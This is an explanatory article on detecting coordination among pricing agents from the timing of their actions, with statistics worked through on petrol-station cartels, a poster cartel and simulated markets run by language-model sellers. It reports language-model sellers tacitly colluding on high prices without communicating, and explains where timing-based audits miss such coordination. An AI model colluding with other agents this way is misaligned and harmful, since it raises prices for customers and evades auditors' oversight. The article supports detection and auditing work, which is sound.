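# Detecting hidden coordination among AI agents from the timing of their actions

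## What counts as coordination, and what the timing of actions can show

Timing analysis of coordination is a set of statistical methods that use records of when several agents acted to infer whether they acted together. An agent here is any program that acts without a person approving each step, such as software that reprices a shop's stock or a language model that edits shared pages. Much of the research concerns prices, because software now sets many of them and sellers who coordinate can charge customers more. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, cite an estimate that by 2015 sellers used algorithms to price roughly a third of the top 1,600 products on Amazon, and a report that by 2018 the average product price there changed every ten minutes.

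Suppose two online shops sell the same poster. At 10:02 one shop's software raises its price to £3.94, and at 10:09 the other shop's software does the same. This happens repeatedly over the next month. An outsider who has seen neither the programs nor any message between the owners could explain it in four ways: chance, a common signal, one program reacting to the other's visible prices, or coordination.

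### Four explanations for one pattern

When programs act often, chance is a plausible explanation for actions that occur close together. Two programs that each change a price dozens of times a day will often do so within minutes of each other even if they are unconnected.

A common signal is an outside event, cost, clock or instruction that several agents respond to. The poster wholesaler may have raised its prices that morning, or both shops may have scheduled their repricing for ten o'clock. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) adds that rivals who use the same pricing algorithm may react in similar ways to outside events. The shared algorithm is only a common signal if the vendor optimises each client's prices separately, but the clients are coordinating through it if it uses their pooled data to maximise their joint profit. The timestamps could look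 much the same in both cases.

In one-sided reaction, a program responds to a rival's action without taking into account how the rival will respond in turn. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes two such programs reacting to each other. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price for an out-of-print textbook at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's software raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so they doubled roughly every three days. Eight rounds at that rate raise the price of the more expensive copy from $3,536,675.57, which Eisen recorded early on, to the peak of $23,698,655.93. The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed it to $134.97.

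Eisen worked out both rules from prices and times alone. He guessed that profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller, while bordeebook did not own the book and needed a margin to buy a copy if anyone ordered one. The two sellers' prices depended on each other almost perfectly for more than a week, but it is hard to see what joint outcome this served, since nobody was going to pay millions of dollars for the book.

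Agents coordinate when their actions depend on one another in a way that serves a joint outcome, such as a price that earns every seller more than competition would. Explicit collusion is coordination reached through communication or agreement. Tacit collusion is coordination that agents sustain without communicating, because each expects the others to respond to what it does. Bichler and colleagues quote an older OECD definition under which competitors sustain tacit collusion "by recognizing their mutual interdependence".

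A British cartel shows how little of this distinction may be visible in price records. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, found that two poster sellers, Trod and GB eye, had agreed by March 2011 not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK site unless a third seller was cheaper. According to the CMA's *Case 50223* (2016), they used two different repricing programs to do this. Trod was already using one when the arrangement began, while GB eye adjusted its prices by hand until it switched to its own program in April. GB eye's program undercut other sellers but matched Trod when Trod had the lowest price. Trod exempted GB eye from its usual undercutting rule by putting it on an "ignore list". If Trod charged £3.99 and nobody charged less, GB eye charged £3.99 too, but if a third seller charged £3.75, GB eye could go below that.

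A shop can adopt a price-matching rule like GB eye's on its own, and its prices would look the same. GB eye's application for leniency and a long trail of emails exposed the cartel. In September 2012, Trod's manager complained that GB eye was undercutting him. A GB eye employee replied that he suspected his own repricer was reacting faster to competitors' moves, with Trod's following after. If he was right, what looked to Trod like cheating was a software delay. The order in which the two sellers changed their prices would then reflect the speed of their software, and an observer could not use it to tell who led the cartel.

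Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between tacit and explicit collusion when software learns its own strategy. Bichler and colleagues classify algorithmic collusion as tacit because learning algorithms can arrive at high prices without communicating or being programmed to do so. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the highly collusive results in the literature appear only when designers choose the algorithms' parameters jointly, aiming for high prices, and that this choice is itself explicit collusion. If so, two programs could exchange no messages and still be carrying out an agreement between their designers. A record of the programs' actions could not settle the matter, because the disputed communication would have taken place before the first action. The distinction matters in practice because competition law generally depends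 on whether there was an agreement.

### The competitive price, the monopoly price and Δ

Judging whether a joint outcome is more profitable than competition requires a competitive benchmark. The competitive price, or Nash price, is the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone in a single round. In the simplest model, where identical sellers offer identical goods, this price equals the cost of supplying one more unit. Where customers see the products as somewhat different, each seller has some market power, so the competitive price is above that cost. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' combined profit and is the price a single owner of all the shops would choose.

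The collusion index, Δ, places the profit that sellers actually earn between those two benchmarks:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A value of 0 means that sellers earn what they would under competition, and 1 means that they earn what a monopolist would. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, gives the benchmarks for a simulated market with four sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit:

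| | Competitive | Monopoly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | 1.331 | 2.054 |
| Profit per seller, per period | 0.0815 | 0.2011 |

If the four sellers earn 0.17 each on average, then Δ = (0.17 − 0.0815) / (0.2011 − 0.0815) = 0.0885 / 0.1196, or about 0.74. The sellers have gained roughly three quarters of what they could by colluding perfectly.

The index is based on profit, which does not rise in proportion to price. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) studies a two-seller version of the same market, in which a price exactly halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels already gives a Δ of 0.70. Above the monopoly price, the index falls because customers stop buying. Lee ran markets in which all four sellers used gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI language model, and found an average Δ of −0.15. The average price was 2.62, well above the monopoly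 level, so the negative index did not indicate fierce competition. The sellers' written plans contained no profit calculation, only a rule to stay near their rivals, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last. The sellers' prices depended strongly on one another and were very high, but there was no sign that a joint plan caused the dependence or the high prices.

Lee's figures also show why sellers need a deterrent to keep a collusive price in place. If one seller cuts its price to 1.50 while the other three stay at the monopoly price, its profit for that period rises from 0.20 to 0.34, a gain of about 0.14, and each rival's profit falls to 0.08. If all four sellers then drop to the competitive price, the seller that cut first earns 0.0815 per period instead of 0.2011. That is a loss of about 0.12 per period, so two such periods more than cancel the gain. If the rivals take three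 periods to notice, however, the seller gains 0.14 three times and the threat of retaliation is much weaker. Response times matter to tacit collusion in particular because a fast, dependable response to a price cut is part of what makes cutting unattractive.

A threat of punishment that works perfectly never has to be carried out, so an observer will see high prices but no punishment in the record.

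### What an auditor can see

Eschenbaum and Meylahn describe a range of access an authority might have, from the algorithms' full code, training data and complete price history to only part of the price history. Firms have reasons to keep code and data confidential, and source code can be hard to interpret even when an auditor gets it. Computing the benchmarks for Δ also requires knowledge of costs and demand. A simulation specifies both, but Eschenbaum and Meylahn note that an auditor probably lacks this information. For agents that do not sell anything, there may be no profit to measure.

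The times of agents' actions are often easier to get. Anyone who checks a public marketplace regularly can track its prices, and shared systems commonly log which account did what and when. But Eschenbaum and Meylahn describe a price history as a single path through each program's policy, which leaves out how the program would have responded in situations that never came up. A price history also mixes strategic moves with responses to market conditions, such as a change in demand.

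Timing data come in two forms. A series sampled at fixed intervals holds one value per agent per interval: the price at each quarter hour, say, or a 1 if the agent acted in that quarter hour and a 0 if it did not. A stream of dated events lists each action with its own timestamp and the agent responsible. Take the two poster shops, A and B, over 45 minutes:

| Form | Data |
| --- | --- |
| Events | A 10:02, B 10:09, A 10:31, B 10:33 |
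| Series for A, every 15 minutes from 10:00 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Series for B, every 15 minutes from 10:00 | 1, 0, 1 |

In the event stream, shop B follows shop A twice, first after seven minutes and then after two, but in the series they appear to move simultaneously. An auditor can always turn events into a series, but cannot recover the order of the events from the series.

### Testing against independence

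Suppose that in one month A raised its price 50 times, and B raised its own within ten minutes of A on 7 of those occasions. Whether 7 is a lot depends on how many such coincidences independent programs would produce. A null model is a statistical description of what the data would look like if the agents were not coordinating. The simplest one treats them as fully independent. If B raises its price about six times a day, at times spread evenly around the clock, then a ten-minute window contains one of B's increases about 4 percent of the time. We would therefore expect about 2 coincidences on average over 50 windows.

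The p-value is the probability, under the null model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Here, if the shops acted independently and at evenly spread times, the chance of 7 or more coincidences would be about 0.004, so that model fits the data poorly. Because the calculation assumes both independence and evenly spread times, 0.004 is not the probability that the shops are innocent.

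An auditor needs a threshold for deciding which pairs of shops to flag. Suppose the rule is to flag any pair with 5 or more coincidences. If the null model is true for a pair, the rule will still flag it about 4.9 percent of the time, and such a flag is a false positive. Among 100 agents there are 4,950 pairs, so the rule would flag around 240 of them even if all 100 agents acted independently.

Statistical power is the probability that a test flags a real effect. If the true rate at which B follows A's increases within ten minutes is 10 percent, rather than the 4 percent expected by chance, the rule flags the pair about 57 percent of the time. If the true rate is 20 percent, this rises to about 98 percent. Weak dependence can easily go unnoticed in a month of data, so a pair that isn't flagged may still be dependent.

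The result changes if both programs make all their increases between eight in the morning and noon because the wholesaler publishes its prices then. B's six daily increases now fall within four hours, so a ten-minute window after one of A's increases contains one of them about 22 percent of the time, and the expected number of coincidences rises from 2 to 11. The 7 observed coincidences are fewer than the common schedule alone would be expected to produce. The first test was right to reject independence around the clock, but it would be wrong to read that rejection as evidence of coordination. Rejecting independence rules out only chance, because dependence also arises when both programs respond to a common signal or when one reacts to the other.

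A version of this problem arises in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), where each language-model agent in a group of ten proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, see one another's guesses or know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all the agents react to "too high" in the same way, they will all lower their guesses at once and overshoot the target, so their guesses move together even though no agent is taking account of any other.

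Riedl compared the data with two kinds of shuffled copy to tell such movement from real complementarity. One kind broke the link between each agent and its own guesses. The other shifted agents' guesses in time, which preserved each agent's rhythm but destroyed its alignment with the other agents. Groups with plain instructions showed strong coupling over time but little coordinated alignment between agents. Alignment towards the goal appeared when Riedl gave the agents individual personas and told them to think about what the others might do.

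In economics, Manski (1993) described the general difficulty in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* and called it the reflection problem. A researcher who sees only how behaviour is distributed in a population cannot infer whether a group's average behaviour influences its members without prior information on who belongs to which group. Even with that information, whether the researcher can infer this depends on how the variables that define the groups relate to those that drive behaviour. In a later lecture, Manski (2006) gave two rival hypotheses for why people in a group may act alike: either each responds to how common the behaviour is, or they face similar environments.

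Timestamps show the order of actions, which a snapshot of behaviour does not. If B moved at 10:01 and A at 10:02, B was not reacting to A's move. But order is less useful for ruling out a common signal. If the wholesaler's price list reaches shop A at 10:00 every morning and shop B at 10:05, A will change its price about five minutes before B all year, even if neither shop ever looks at the other's price.

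## Lead-lag analysis: who moves first and how long the others take

In a lead-lag relation, one agent's actions regularly follow another's after some delay. An auditor can look for one using only timestamps, by listing how long each seller takes to move after each of its rivals and comparing those delays with what unconnected sellers would produce.

### Measuring the delays

The first step is to decide which price changes count. In *Learning to Coordinate*, a study of petrol stations in Perth, Australia, Byrne and de Roos (2019) counted a price jump only when a station raised its price by at least 6 cents a litre from one day to the next. This excluded minor adjustments.

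When a chain has many stations, the analyst also needs a rule for when the chain as a whole has moved. *Collusive Upward Gasoline Price Movements in Medium-Sized German Cities* (Neukirch and Wein, 2016) dates a chain's increase from the moment more than half of its stations in a town have raised their prices. In the paper's worked example, one of Aral's three stations raises its price at 18:05 and a second at 18:10, so Aral's increase starts at 18:10. The first Shell station follows at 19:00 and the first independent station at 19:25, which gives delays of 50 and 75 minutes.

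The auditor then pairs each increase with the next increase by each rival. Take two sellers over one day:

| A raises its price | B's next increase | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 02:00 | 05:00 | 3 hours |
| 07:00 | 10:00 | 3 hours |
| 15:00 | 18:00 | 3 hours |
| 19:00 | 21:00 | 2 hours |

With a few hundred such pairs, a histogram of the delays shows whether they cluster. Short delays are more common than long ones even when the sellers are unconnected. If B raised its price four times a day at random moments, its next increase would come within an hour after A's about 15 percent of the time, but in the fourth hour only about 9 percent of the time, because that requires three hours without an increase. A cluster at three hours is therefore more surprising than an equally large one at ten minutes.

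Cross-correlation uses all the increases at once instead of pairing each with the next. Divide the day into hours and let aₜ be 1 if A raised its price in hour t and 0 if it did not, with bₜ the same for B. The cross-correlation at lag k is

r(k) = Σ (aₜ − ā)(bₜ₊ₖ − b̄) / √( Σ (aₜ − ā)² × Σ (bₜ − b̄)² )

where ā and b̄ are the averages of the two series. A high value at a positive k means that B tends to move k hours after A, and a high value at a negative k means that B tends to move first. In the example both averages are 4/24, and each sum under the root is 3.33. At a lag of three hours the numerator is 2.25, so r(3) is about 0.68. At two hours r is 0.08, and at zero it is −0.20.

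As a rough guide, values beyond ±2/√n are unusual for unrelated series of length n. That threshold is 0.41 for one day of hourly data and 0.07 for a month. Even so, two or three of the 49 lags from −24 to +24 hours can be expected to exceed it by chance. The guide also fails when both series have a daily or weekly rhythm, as prices often do.

The shape of the plot hints at the mechanism. A narrow peak away from zero suggests a fixed delay, perhaps from software that checks rivals on a schedule or a company policy of waiting a set time. A common signal that reaches firms at different times, like the wholesaler's price list, would also produce one. A broad hump suggests that response times vary, perhaps because a manager has to notice the change and approve a reply. A peak at zero suggests a common signal, or reactions too fast for the data to record. Since 2026, Germany has allowed petrol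 stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon, a rule discussed in *Tackling High Fuel Prices* (Rengier and Preetz, 2026). Such a rule puts every station's increase at lag zero even if no station is watching another.

Regular rhythms also make the direction ambiguous. If A raises its price every Wednesday and B every Thursday, the plot has one peak at plus one day and another, just as high, at minus six days. The record fits A leading B by one day and B leading A by six days equally well. Only a break in the routine, such as a week in which A does not raise its price, can distinguish the two explanations.

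### Exactly three hours at German petrol stations

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, studied delays like these in its fuel market inquiry, *Sektoruntersuchung Kraftstoffe* (2011). It collected every price change between 1 January 2007 and 30 June 2010 at 407 petrol stations in and around Hamburg, Leipzig, Cologne and Munich. The sample covered 19 companies and contained about 3 million data points. The authority used the times in the companies' own price records, which are more precise than the times at which a competitor noticed and reported a change.

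Either Shell or Aral, BP's German brand, started nearly all the large price increases that spread across regions. The other raised its prices exactly three hours later. The other three large companies, Esso, Total and Jet, followed at set intervals. In Neukirch and Wein's summary of the report, 90 percent of Aral's stations followed when Shell led. About 70 percent of Esso's stations followed three to six hours after a round began, and Jet followed after five hours or the next morning. Price cuts were more frequent than increases, but smaller and more local.

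The three-hour delay held whichever company raised its prices first, which is hard to explain unless each was responding to the other's increase. If Shell had simply received news of wholesale costs three hours after Aral did, Aral would always have led. A shared timetable would also have fixed the order.

The inquiry also found that contracts obliged station tenants and staff to check particular competitors' prices several times a day, usually by driving past, and report them to head office. The average station watched 3.4 competitors. For stations belonging to the five large companies, more than two thirds of these competitors belonged to the other four. People driving past at various times of day would notice an increase after varying delays, so a response after exactly three hours looks more like head-office policy than the time it took to notice the increase.

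Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, said that given the structure of the market "agreements are not necessarily required" because the companies had, so to speak, an implicit understanding. The five sold 65 percent of Germany's fuel, could easily see each other's prices and depended on one another through deals to exchange fuel. Any company that departed from the others' pricing could expect immediate punishment from them. Such a company can work out for itself that a price increase will succeed if the others match it, and that they probably will.

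The authority was examining how the market worked, not trying to prove a cartel, so it did not need to find an agreement. It mainly concluded that the five companies together formed a dominant oligopoly, a finding it could use to oppose mergers that would concentrate the market further. The report describes the price patterns as conscious parallel conduct. It treats watching a competitor's prices as lawful and normal competition, but contact between staff of competing stations to exchange information would raise a problem under cartel law.

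Some economists doubted that the pattern was evidence of coordination. Friederiszick (2011) argued that such cycles, known as Edgeworth cycles, do not fit the standard model of coordinated behaviour, and quoted a summary of Michael Noel's research suggesting that they indicate a competitive market. In an Edgeworth cycle, sellers undercut each other in small steps until they have almost no margin left. One of them then raises its price sharply, and the rest follow because they too earn almost nothing at the old price. A rival's quick response to an increase is therefore consistent with competition as well as collusion. German prices later had this general shape. The Bundeskartellamt (2014) found that, on average, prices rose once a day by 9 cents and fell four times by 2.5 cents.

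The delays had become much shorter by then. An earlier study by Neukirch and Wein, summarised in their 2016 paper, found that in spring and September 2014 Aral and Shell followed each other within 5 to 30 minutes. Esso and Total took an hour to an hour and a half, and Jet usually took more than two and a half hours. The brands' order had hardly changed. In the towns of 60,000 to 100,000 people where all five brands had stations, Aral or Shell started 1,106 of the 1,179 evening rounds of diesel increases.

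Repeating the analysis on more recent prices would be harder. According to the Bundeskartellamt's *Competition conditions in the refining and wholesale of fuels* (2025), stations changed their prices four or five times a day in 2014 and 18 times a day on average in early 2024. A station that makes 18 changes a day at random times will make its next one after 80 minutes on average, whatever its rivals do. Pairing each change with a rival's next one would therefore produce many short delays that aren't responses.

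### How BP taught Perth to raise prices on Thursdays

The German inquiry describes a pattern that was already in place, while Byrne and de Roos show one forming in daily prices for every petrol station in Perth from 2001 to 2015. A state scheme called Fuelwatch required each station to submit the next day's price by 2 p.m., published all the prices that afternoon, and held each station to its price for 24 hours from 6 a.m. The shortest possible delay in responding to another station's price was therefore one day.

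BP was the largest chain, with about 22 percent of the stations. In April 2009, after a shock to oil prices had disrupted the usual cycle, it began raising prices across its whole network on Wednesdays, and its rivals followed on Thursdays. In August a rival chain, Caltex, switched to Fridays, and the other rivals did the same. BP kept raising prices on Wednesdays for another four months, so its prices were 10 to 15 percent above its rivals' for two days every week. It then gave in, and the cycle broke down over the summer.

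In one week of March 2010, BP skipped Wednesday and raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday instead. The following week Caltex and the two supermarket chains, Coles and Woolworths, raised theirs on Thursday, while BP went back to leading on Wednesdays with only some of its stations. About ten weeks later BP skipped Wednesday again. 40 BP stations and 33 Caltex stations raised prices on Thursday, but Coles and Woolworths waited until Friday.

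That second skipped Wednesday shows that Coles and Woolworths were following BP. If they had only been keeping to a weekly timetable, they would have raised their prices on Thursday as usual, but they delayed because BP had not gone first.

Byrne and de Roos interpret the skipped Wednesday as BP's experiment to see whether rivals would raise prices without a leader. BP repeated it five times, and in the first two repeats Coles and Woolworths raised their prices on Thursday without waiting for BP. BP meanwhile led with fewer and fewer stations, and in August 2012 it stopped leading. From then on the four chains raised their prices on the same day, even though each had to submit its prices before seeing the others'.

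Price leadership is the practice in which one seller changes its price first and the others treat that change as a guide. In Perth, BP's changes signalled both the day and the amount of the increase to rival petrol chains. Between March 2010 and August 2012, each rival chain's median price on Thursday equalled the median at BP's leading stations on Wednesday in at least 90 percent of weeks. Over the same period, the chains settled on cutting prices by exactly 2 cents a day between increases, so a higher price on Thursday meant higher prices all week.

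An auditor tracking the lag would have seen the peak move from one day to zero in August 2012. The sellers were still coordinating, but they had learned the pattern well enough to do without a leader. The typical Thursday margin kept rising, from about 16 cents a litre to 19 by January 2015.

Byrne and de Roos cannot rule out that managers also talked by phone. They argue that the slow, uneven change in the behaviour of BP's rivals suggests communication through prices. They also found that wholesale costs did not predict when BP would run an experiment.

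Later research on Melbourne suggests that sellers can bargain over the delay itself. Six large petrol retailers there could see each other's prices at every station in near real time through a private platform, Informed Sources. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* reports Byrne's account, in which BP and Coles raised prices first and let Woolworths wait some hours before following. Woolworths won extra customers while it was still cheaper, which in effect rewarded it for going along with the increase. When it held out too long, the leaders let prices collapse, once to below wholesale cost for four weeks.

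*Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026) describes three turbulent years in which retailers bargained over their response delays before reaching a stable arrangement. Margins rose by about 30 percent over the period studied. The delays varied because of the bargaining, so an auditor who looked only for a narrow peak could have dismissed the most informative part of the record as noise.

### Fast software and higher prices without collusion

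Real lags can also occur without collusion. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy medicines at five large American online retailers between April 2018 and October 2019. Two of the retailers could change a price at any hour. One updated its prices once a day, early in the morning, and the other two once a week, just after midnight on Sunday.

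Brown and MacKay tested whether the fast retailers were reacting to the slow ones by comparing 348 price changes by one of the weekly retailers with weeks in which the same retailer could have changed a price but didn't. The comparison weeks show how often the fast retailers would have changed their prices anyway. In the 72 hours after a change by the slow retailer, the fastest one made about 0.8 more changes to the same product's price than it otherwise would have, on a base of 5.7. The other fast retailer made 0.3 more, on a base of 0.9.

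The extra changes began only after the slow retailer had moved. If a cost increase or a surge in demand had driven both, the fast retailer would normally have reacted first. The response formed a broad hump over two or three days, even though the software could change a price within the hour. Brown and MacKay suggest that the retailers may have needed time to collect and process their rivals' prices.

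The daily retailer also charged about 10 percent more than the fastest for identical products, and the weekly ones charged about 30 percent more. Brown and MacKay explain this with a model in which prices rise even though no seller punishes another or gives up profit now in return for later cooperation.

Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 10 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price) units. If one seller is faster and can always react to the other's price, its most profitable price is (10 + the slow seller's price) / 4. For every dollar the slow seller adds to its price, the fast seller adds 25 cents. The slow seller therefore loses fewer customers by raising its price than it would if the fast seller's price stayed fixed, so it charges more.

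| | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both choose at once | 3.33 | 3.33 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Fast seller reacts | 3.57 | 3.39 | 22.3 | 23.0 |
| Joint monopoly | 5.00 | 5.00 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Both sellers' prices and profits are higher than when they choose at the same time, and the fast seller charges less than the slow one, as in the allergy data. The collusion index Δ is about 0.16, although each seller is only maximizing its own profit given how the other behaves. Brown and MacKay's own model, fitted to the five retailers, implied prices 5 percent higher on average, and profits 10 percent higher, than if all five had set prices simultaneously. In a letter to the CMA, MacKay and Brown wrote that algorithms can produce higher prices "without the need for collusion".

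### Language models that lead and follow

Lee's simulated markets can be used to compare how sellers follow each other with how much they collude. Each market had four sellers, each running on one of four inexpensive language models from different companies. Lee tested eleven combinations: four with the same model for every seller, six with two sellers on each of two models, and one with a different model for each seller. Each combination was run 20 times, with each run lasting 200 rounds. The sellers could not communicate. They set their prices simultaneously, after seeing everyone's prices from the last 20 rounds, and were told to maximise their own long-run profit.

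Lee also recorded what each model did when a rival newly undercut it by at least a cent. The last two columns give the share of these cases in which the model lowered its own price in the next round, across all the markets it took part in.

| Model | Δ when all four sellers use it | Average opening price | Cuts after an undercut, rounds 2–30 | Cuts after an undercut, rounds 31–200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
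| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 2.50 | 54% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 3.00 | 51% | 22% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | 2.74 | 63% | 31% |
| gpt-5-nano | −0.15 | 1.87 | 23% | 30% |

Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, both well above the monopoly price of 2.05. Prices then fell for up to 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude almost stopped changing theirs. Markets that included Gemini started at higher prices, and those that paired it with one other model also tended to settle at higher prices. Two Gemini sellers with two DeepSeek sellers reached a Δ of 0.73, against 0.24 for DeepSeek alone, and Gemini with Claude reached 0.92. With one seller on each model, Δ was only 0.02. The differences between individual mixtures and their single-model counterparts are statistically weak once Lee corrects for testing seven of them.

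Gemini led these markets by setting a high price that the others settled near, not by moving first, since all the sellers moved at once. DeepSeek profited more than Gemini in the markets they shared. Over the last 50 rounds of those markets, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79. The six-cent difference drew enough customers away from Gemini to give DeepSeek's sellers a Δ of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini's. Gemini could have closed the gap by cutting its price, but by then it did so only about one in five times that it was undercut.

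In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini, the leader, therefore earned the least of the three models that colluded to any degree. When all four models shared a market, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek, but Gemini still earned less than both. BP had been at a similar disadvantage in Perth, when its prices were above its rivals' for two days a week. An investigator who assumes that the seller who led a price increase gained the most from it could easily pick the wrong seller.

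Lag measurements would have been a poor way to rank Lee's markets by degree of collusion. When all four sellers ran on Claude, prices changed in fewer than one of the last 50 rounds on average, so there were almost no price changes to pair, yet the sellers collected 79 percent of the gains from perfect collusion. In the GPT markets, where sellers made less than competitive profits, prices changed in about 23 of the last 50 rounds. In the later rounds, GPT sellers moved to within two cents of a rival after 68 percent of new undercuts. Lee used a single set of instructions and kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so more capable models may behave differently.

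### What the follower gives up

Aral, Shell, Coles and the online retailers all watched and responded to their competitors. A stable lag can establish such a response if a common signal has been ruled out, for example by a swap of roles, a skipped week or a set of comparison weeks. Whether the response is competitive or collusive depends on what the follower gives up. A competitive seller follows an increase because its own most profitable price has gone up, whereas a colluding seller raises its price beyond that level and gives up customers it could have won.

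The size of the response can help tell these explanations apart. In Neukirch and Wein's earlier study, Shell raised its price by 1 to 1.2 cents for each cent that Aral had raised its own, while Jet raised its price by 0.04 to 0.35 cents. Shell's response looks large beside the quarter of a cent that the fast seller in the two-seller example would have added. But drivers see little difference between stations' petrol, and when products are nearly identical, a seller's best response to a competitor's high price is to charge slightly less. Its price would then also rise almost cent for cent with the competitor's. Without knowing how readily drivers switch stations, we can't tell which explanation is right for Shell.

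Byrne and de Roos cite an estimate that a 1 percent price cut at a single station raises its sales that day by about 20 percent. At a price of 140 cents and a margin of 15, undercutting by one cent would bring in about 14 percent more customers and raise the day's profit by about 7 percent. BP's rivals in Perth could see its Wednesday price before setting their own for Thursday, and week after week they matched it to the cent. They passed up an easy gain, which is hard to explain as competitive matching. We would expect this from sellers who were coordinating, whether or not they ever spoke to each other.

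## Granger tests: does one agent's past help predict another's next move?

A Granger test measures how much one agent's past actions improve the prediction of another's next move, beyond what the second agent's own past provides. Two sellers' actions can be strongly cross-correlated even if neither responds to the other. If one petrol chain raises its prices every Wednesday and another every Thursday, the cross-correlation peaks at a lag of one day even if both are only following a timetable. But the second chain's weekly pattern is enough to predict its Thursday rise, so knowing what the first chain did on Wednesday does not improve the forecast.

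If an auditor in Perth had recorded only the dates of price increases, a Granger test would have discarded most of the evidence. In an ordinary week, Coles's routine predicted its Thursday increase as well as BP's Wednesday increase did. BP's past would have improved the prediction only in weeks when BP skipped Wednesday and Coles waited. The amounts were more informative because Coles usually matched BP's new price to the cent, which Coles's own past could not predict.

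### Two forecasts of the same price

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, defined one series as causing another if a forecaster with all available information would predict the second less well without the first. The definition relies on the order of events and the assumption that "the future cannot cause the past", and it doesn't require explaining how the influence works. Since nobody has all available information, Granger limited the comparison to a chosen set of series, so any result holds only relative to that set.

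Suppose that sellers A and B play a pricing game for 300 rounds, and let aₜ and bₜ be their prices in round t. The restricted regression predicts B's price from B's own last five prices:

bₜ = α₀ + α₁bₜ₋₁ + … + α₅bₜ₋₅ + error

The unrestricted regression adds A's last five prices:

bₜ = α₀ + α₁bₜ₋₁ + … + α₅bₜ₋₅ + β₁aₜ₋₁ + … + β₅aₜ₋₅ + error

The null hypothesis is that β₁ to β₅ are all zero, so that A's past adds nothing. The auditor fits each regression separately, choosing the coefficients that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. That minimum is the residual sum of squares, or RSS. The unrestricted regression always fits at least as well, because its extra coefficients can be zero. The F-statistic shows whether it fits better by more than chance would explain:

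F = [(RSSᵣ − RSSᵤ) / L] / [RSSᵤ / (n − 2L − 1)]

Here RSSᵣ and RSSᵤ are the residual sums of squares from the restricted and unrestricted regressions, L is the number of lags, n is the number of usable rounds, and 2L + 1 is the number of coefficients in the unrestricted regression.

Say that RSSᵣ is 120 and RSSᵤ is 108. The first five rounds lack a full set of past prices, which leaves 295 usable ones. Then

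F = [(120 − 108) / 5] / [108 / (295 − 11)] = 2.4 / 0.380 ≈ 6.3

If A's past were irrelevant, F would average about 1 and would exceed about 2.2 only 5 percent of the time. A value of 6.3 has a p-value of about 0.00001, so the auditor rejects the null hypothesis and records a link from A to B. The auditor then repeats the test with the sellers swapped to check for a link from B to A. Granger called links in both directions "feedback."

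F grows with the number of rounds, so a small influence can produce a large F. In the example, A's past removed 10 percent of the squared error in predicting B. In a game of 60 rounds, the same reduction would give an F just under 1, and the auditor would record no link. In a game of 3,000 rounds, a reduction of 0.4 percent would be enough for the auditor to record a link. F also has no sign, so B could be matching A's increases or doing the opposite. The β coefficients can show which, but a seller that matches increases may still be competing, as the last section showed.

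### Assumptions behind the test

The standard Granger test assumes that both series are stationary, meaning that their average, spread and relation to their own past stay the same over time. A price that wanders without returning to any usual level is not stationary, and two such prices can appear related when they are not. In *LLM as a Risk Manager*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) followed the usual procedure of checking each series for such wandering with the augmented Dickey–Fuller test and, where they found it, replacing the values with their day-to-day changes. An auditor who does this with prices can no longer tell from the series how high the prices are.

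Relationships between sellers can also change. BP led the Perth market until August 2012 and then stopped, so a single regression over the whole period would describe neither phase accurately.

The auditor must also choose the number of lags. With hourly data and two lags, a Granger test could miss Aral's response to Shell if it comes exactly three hours later. Five-minute data would need 36 lags to cover three hours, and the unrestricted regression would have 73 coefficients to estimate. Analysts often choose the number of lags using a formula such as the Akaike information criterion, whose score improves with a closer fit and worsens with each extra coefficient. Trying several lag lengths and keeping the most significant result raises the chance of finding a false link above the stated 5 percent.

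The third assumption is that no outside cause drives both series. Granger warned that leaving out a third series that affects the other two can produce "spurious causality". For instance, if a wholesaler's price list reaches A before B, A's past prices will help predict B's.

A hidden common cause can also mask a real influence. *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) gives two conditions for concluding from a missing Granger link that one variable has no direct effect on another. There must be no hidden common cause, and a non-degeneracy condition must hold. In practice, the second condition means that A's past must vary in ways the other data do not already predict, so a seller that never changes its price fails it.

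One safeguard is to test the forecasts on new data. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), who studied whether advertising drives consumer spending or the reverse, argued that the best information about causation comes from how well a model forecasts data outside the sample used to fit it. An auditor with 300 rounds could fit both regressions to the first 200 and check whether A's past still improves the forecasts of B in the last 100.

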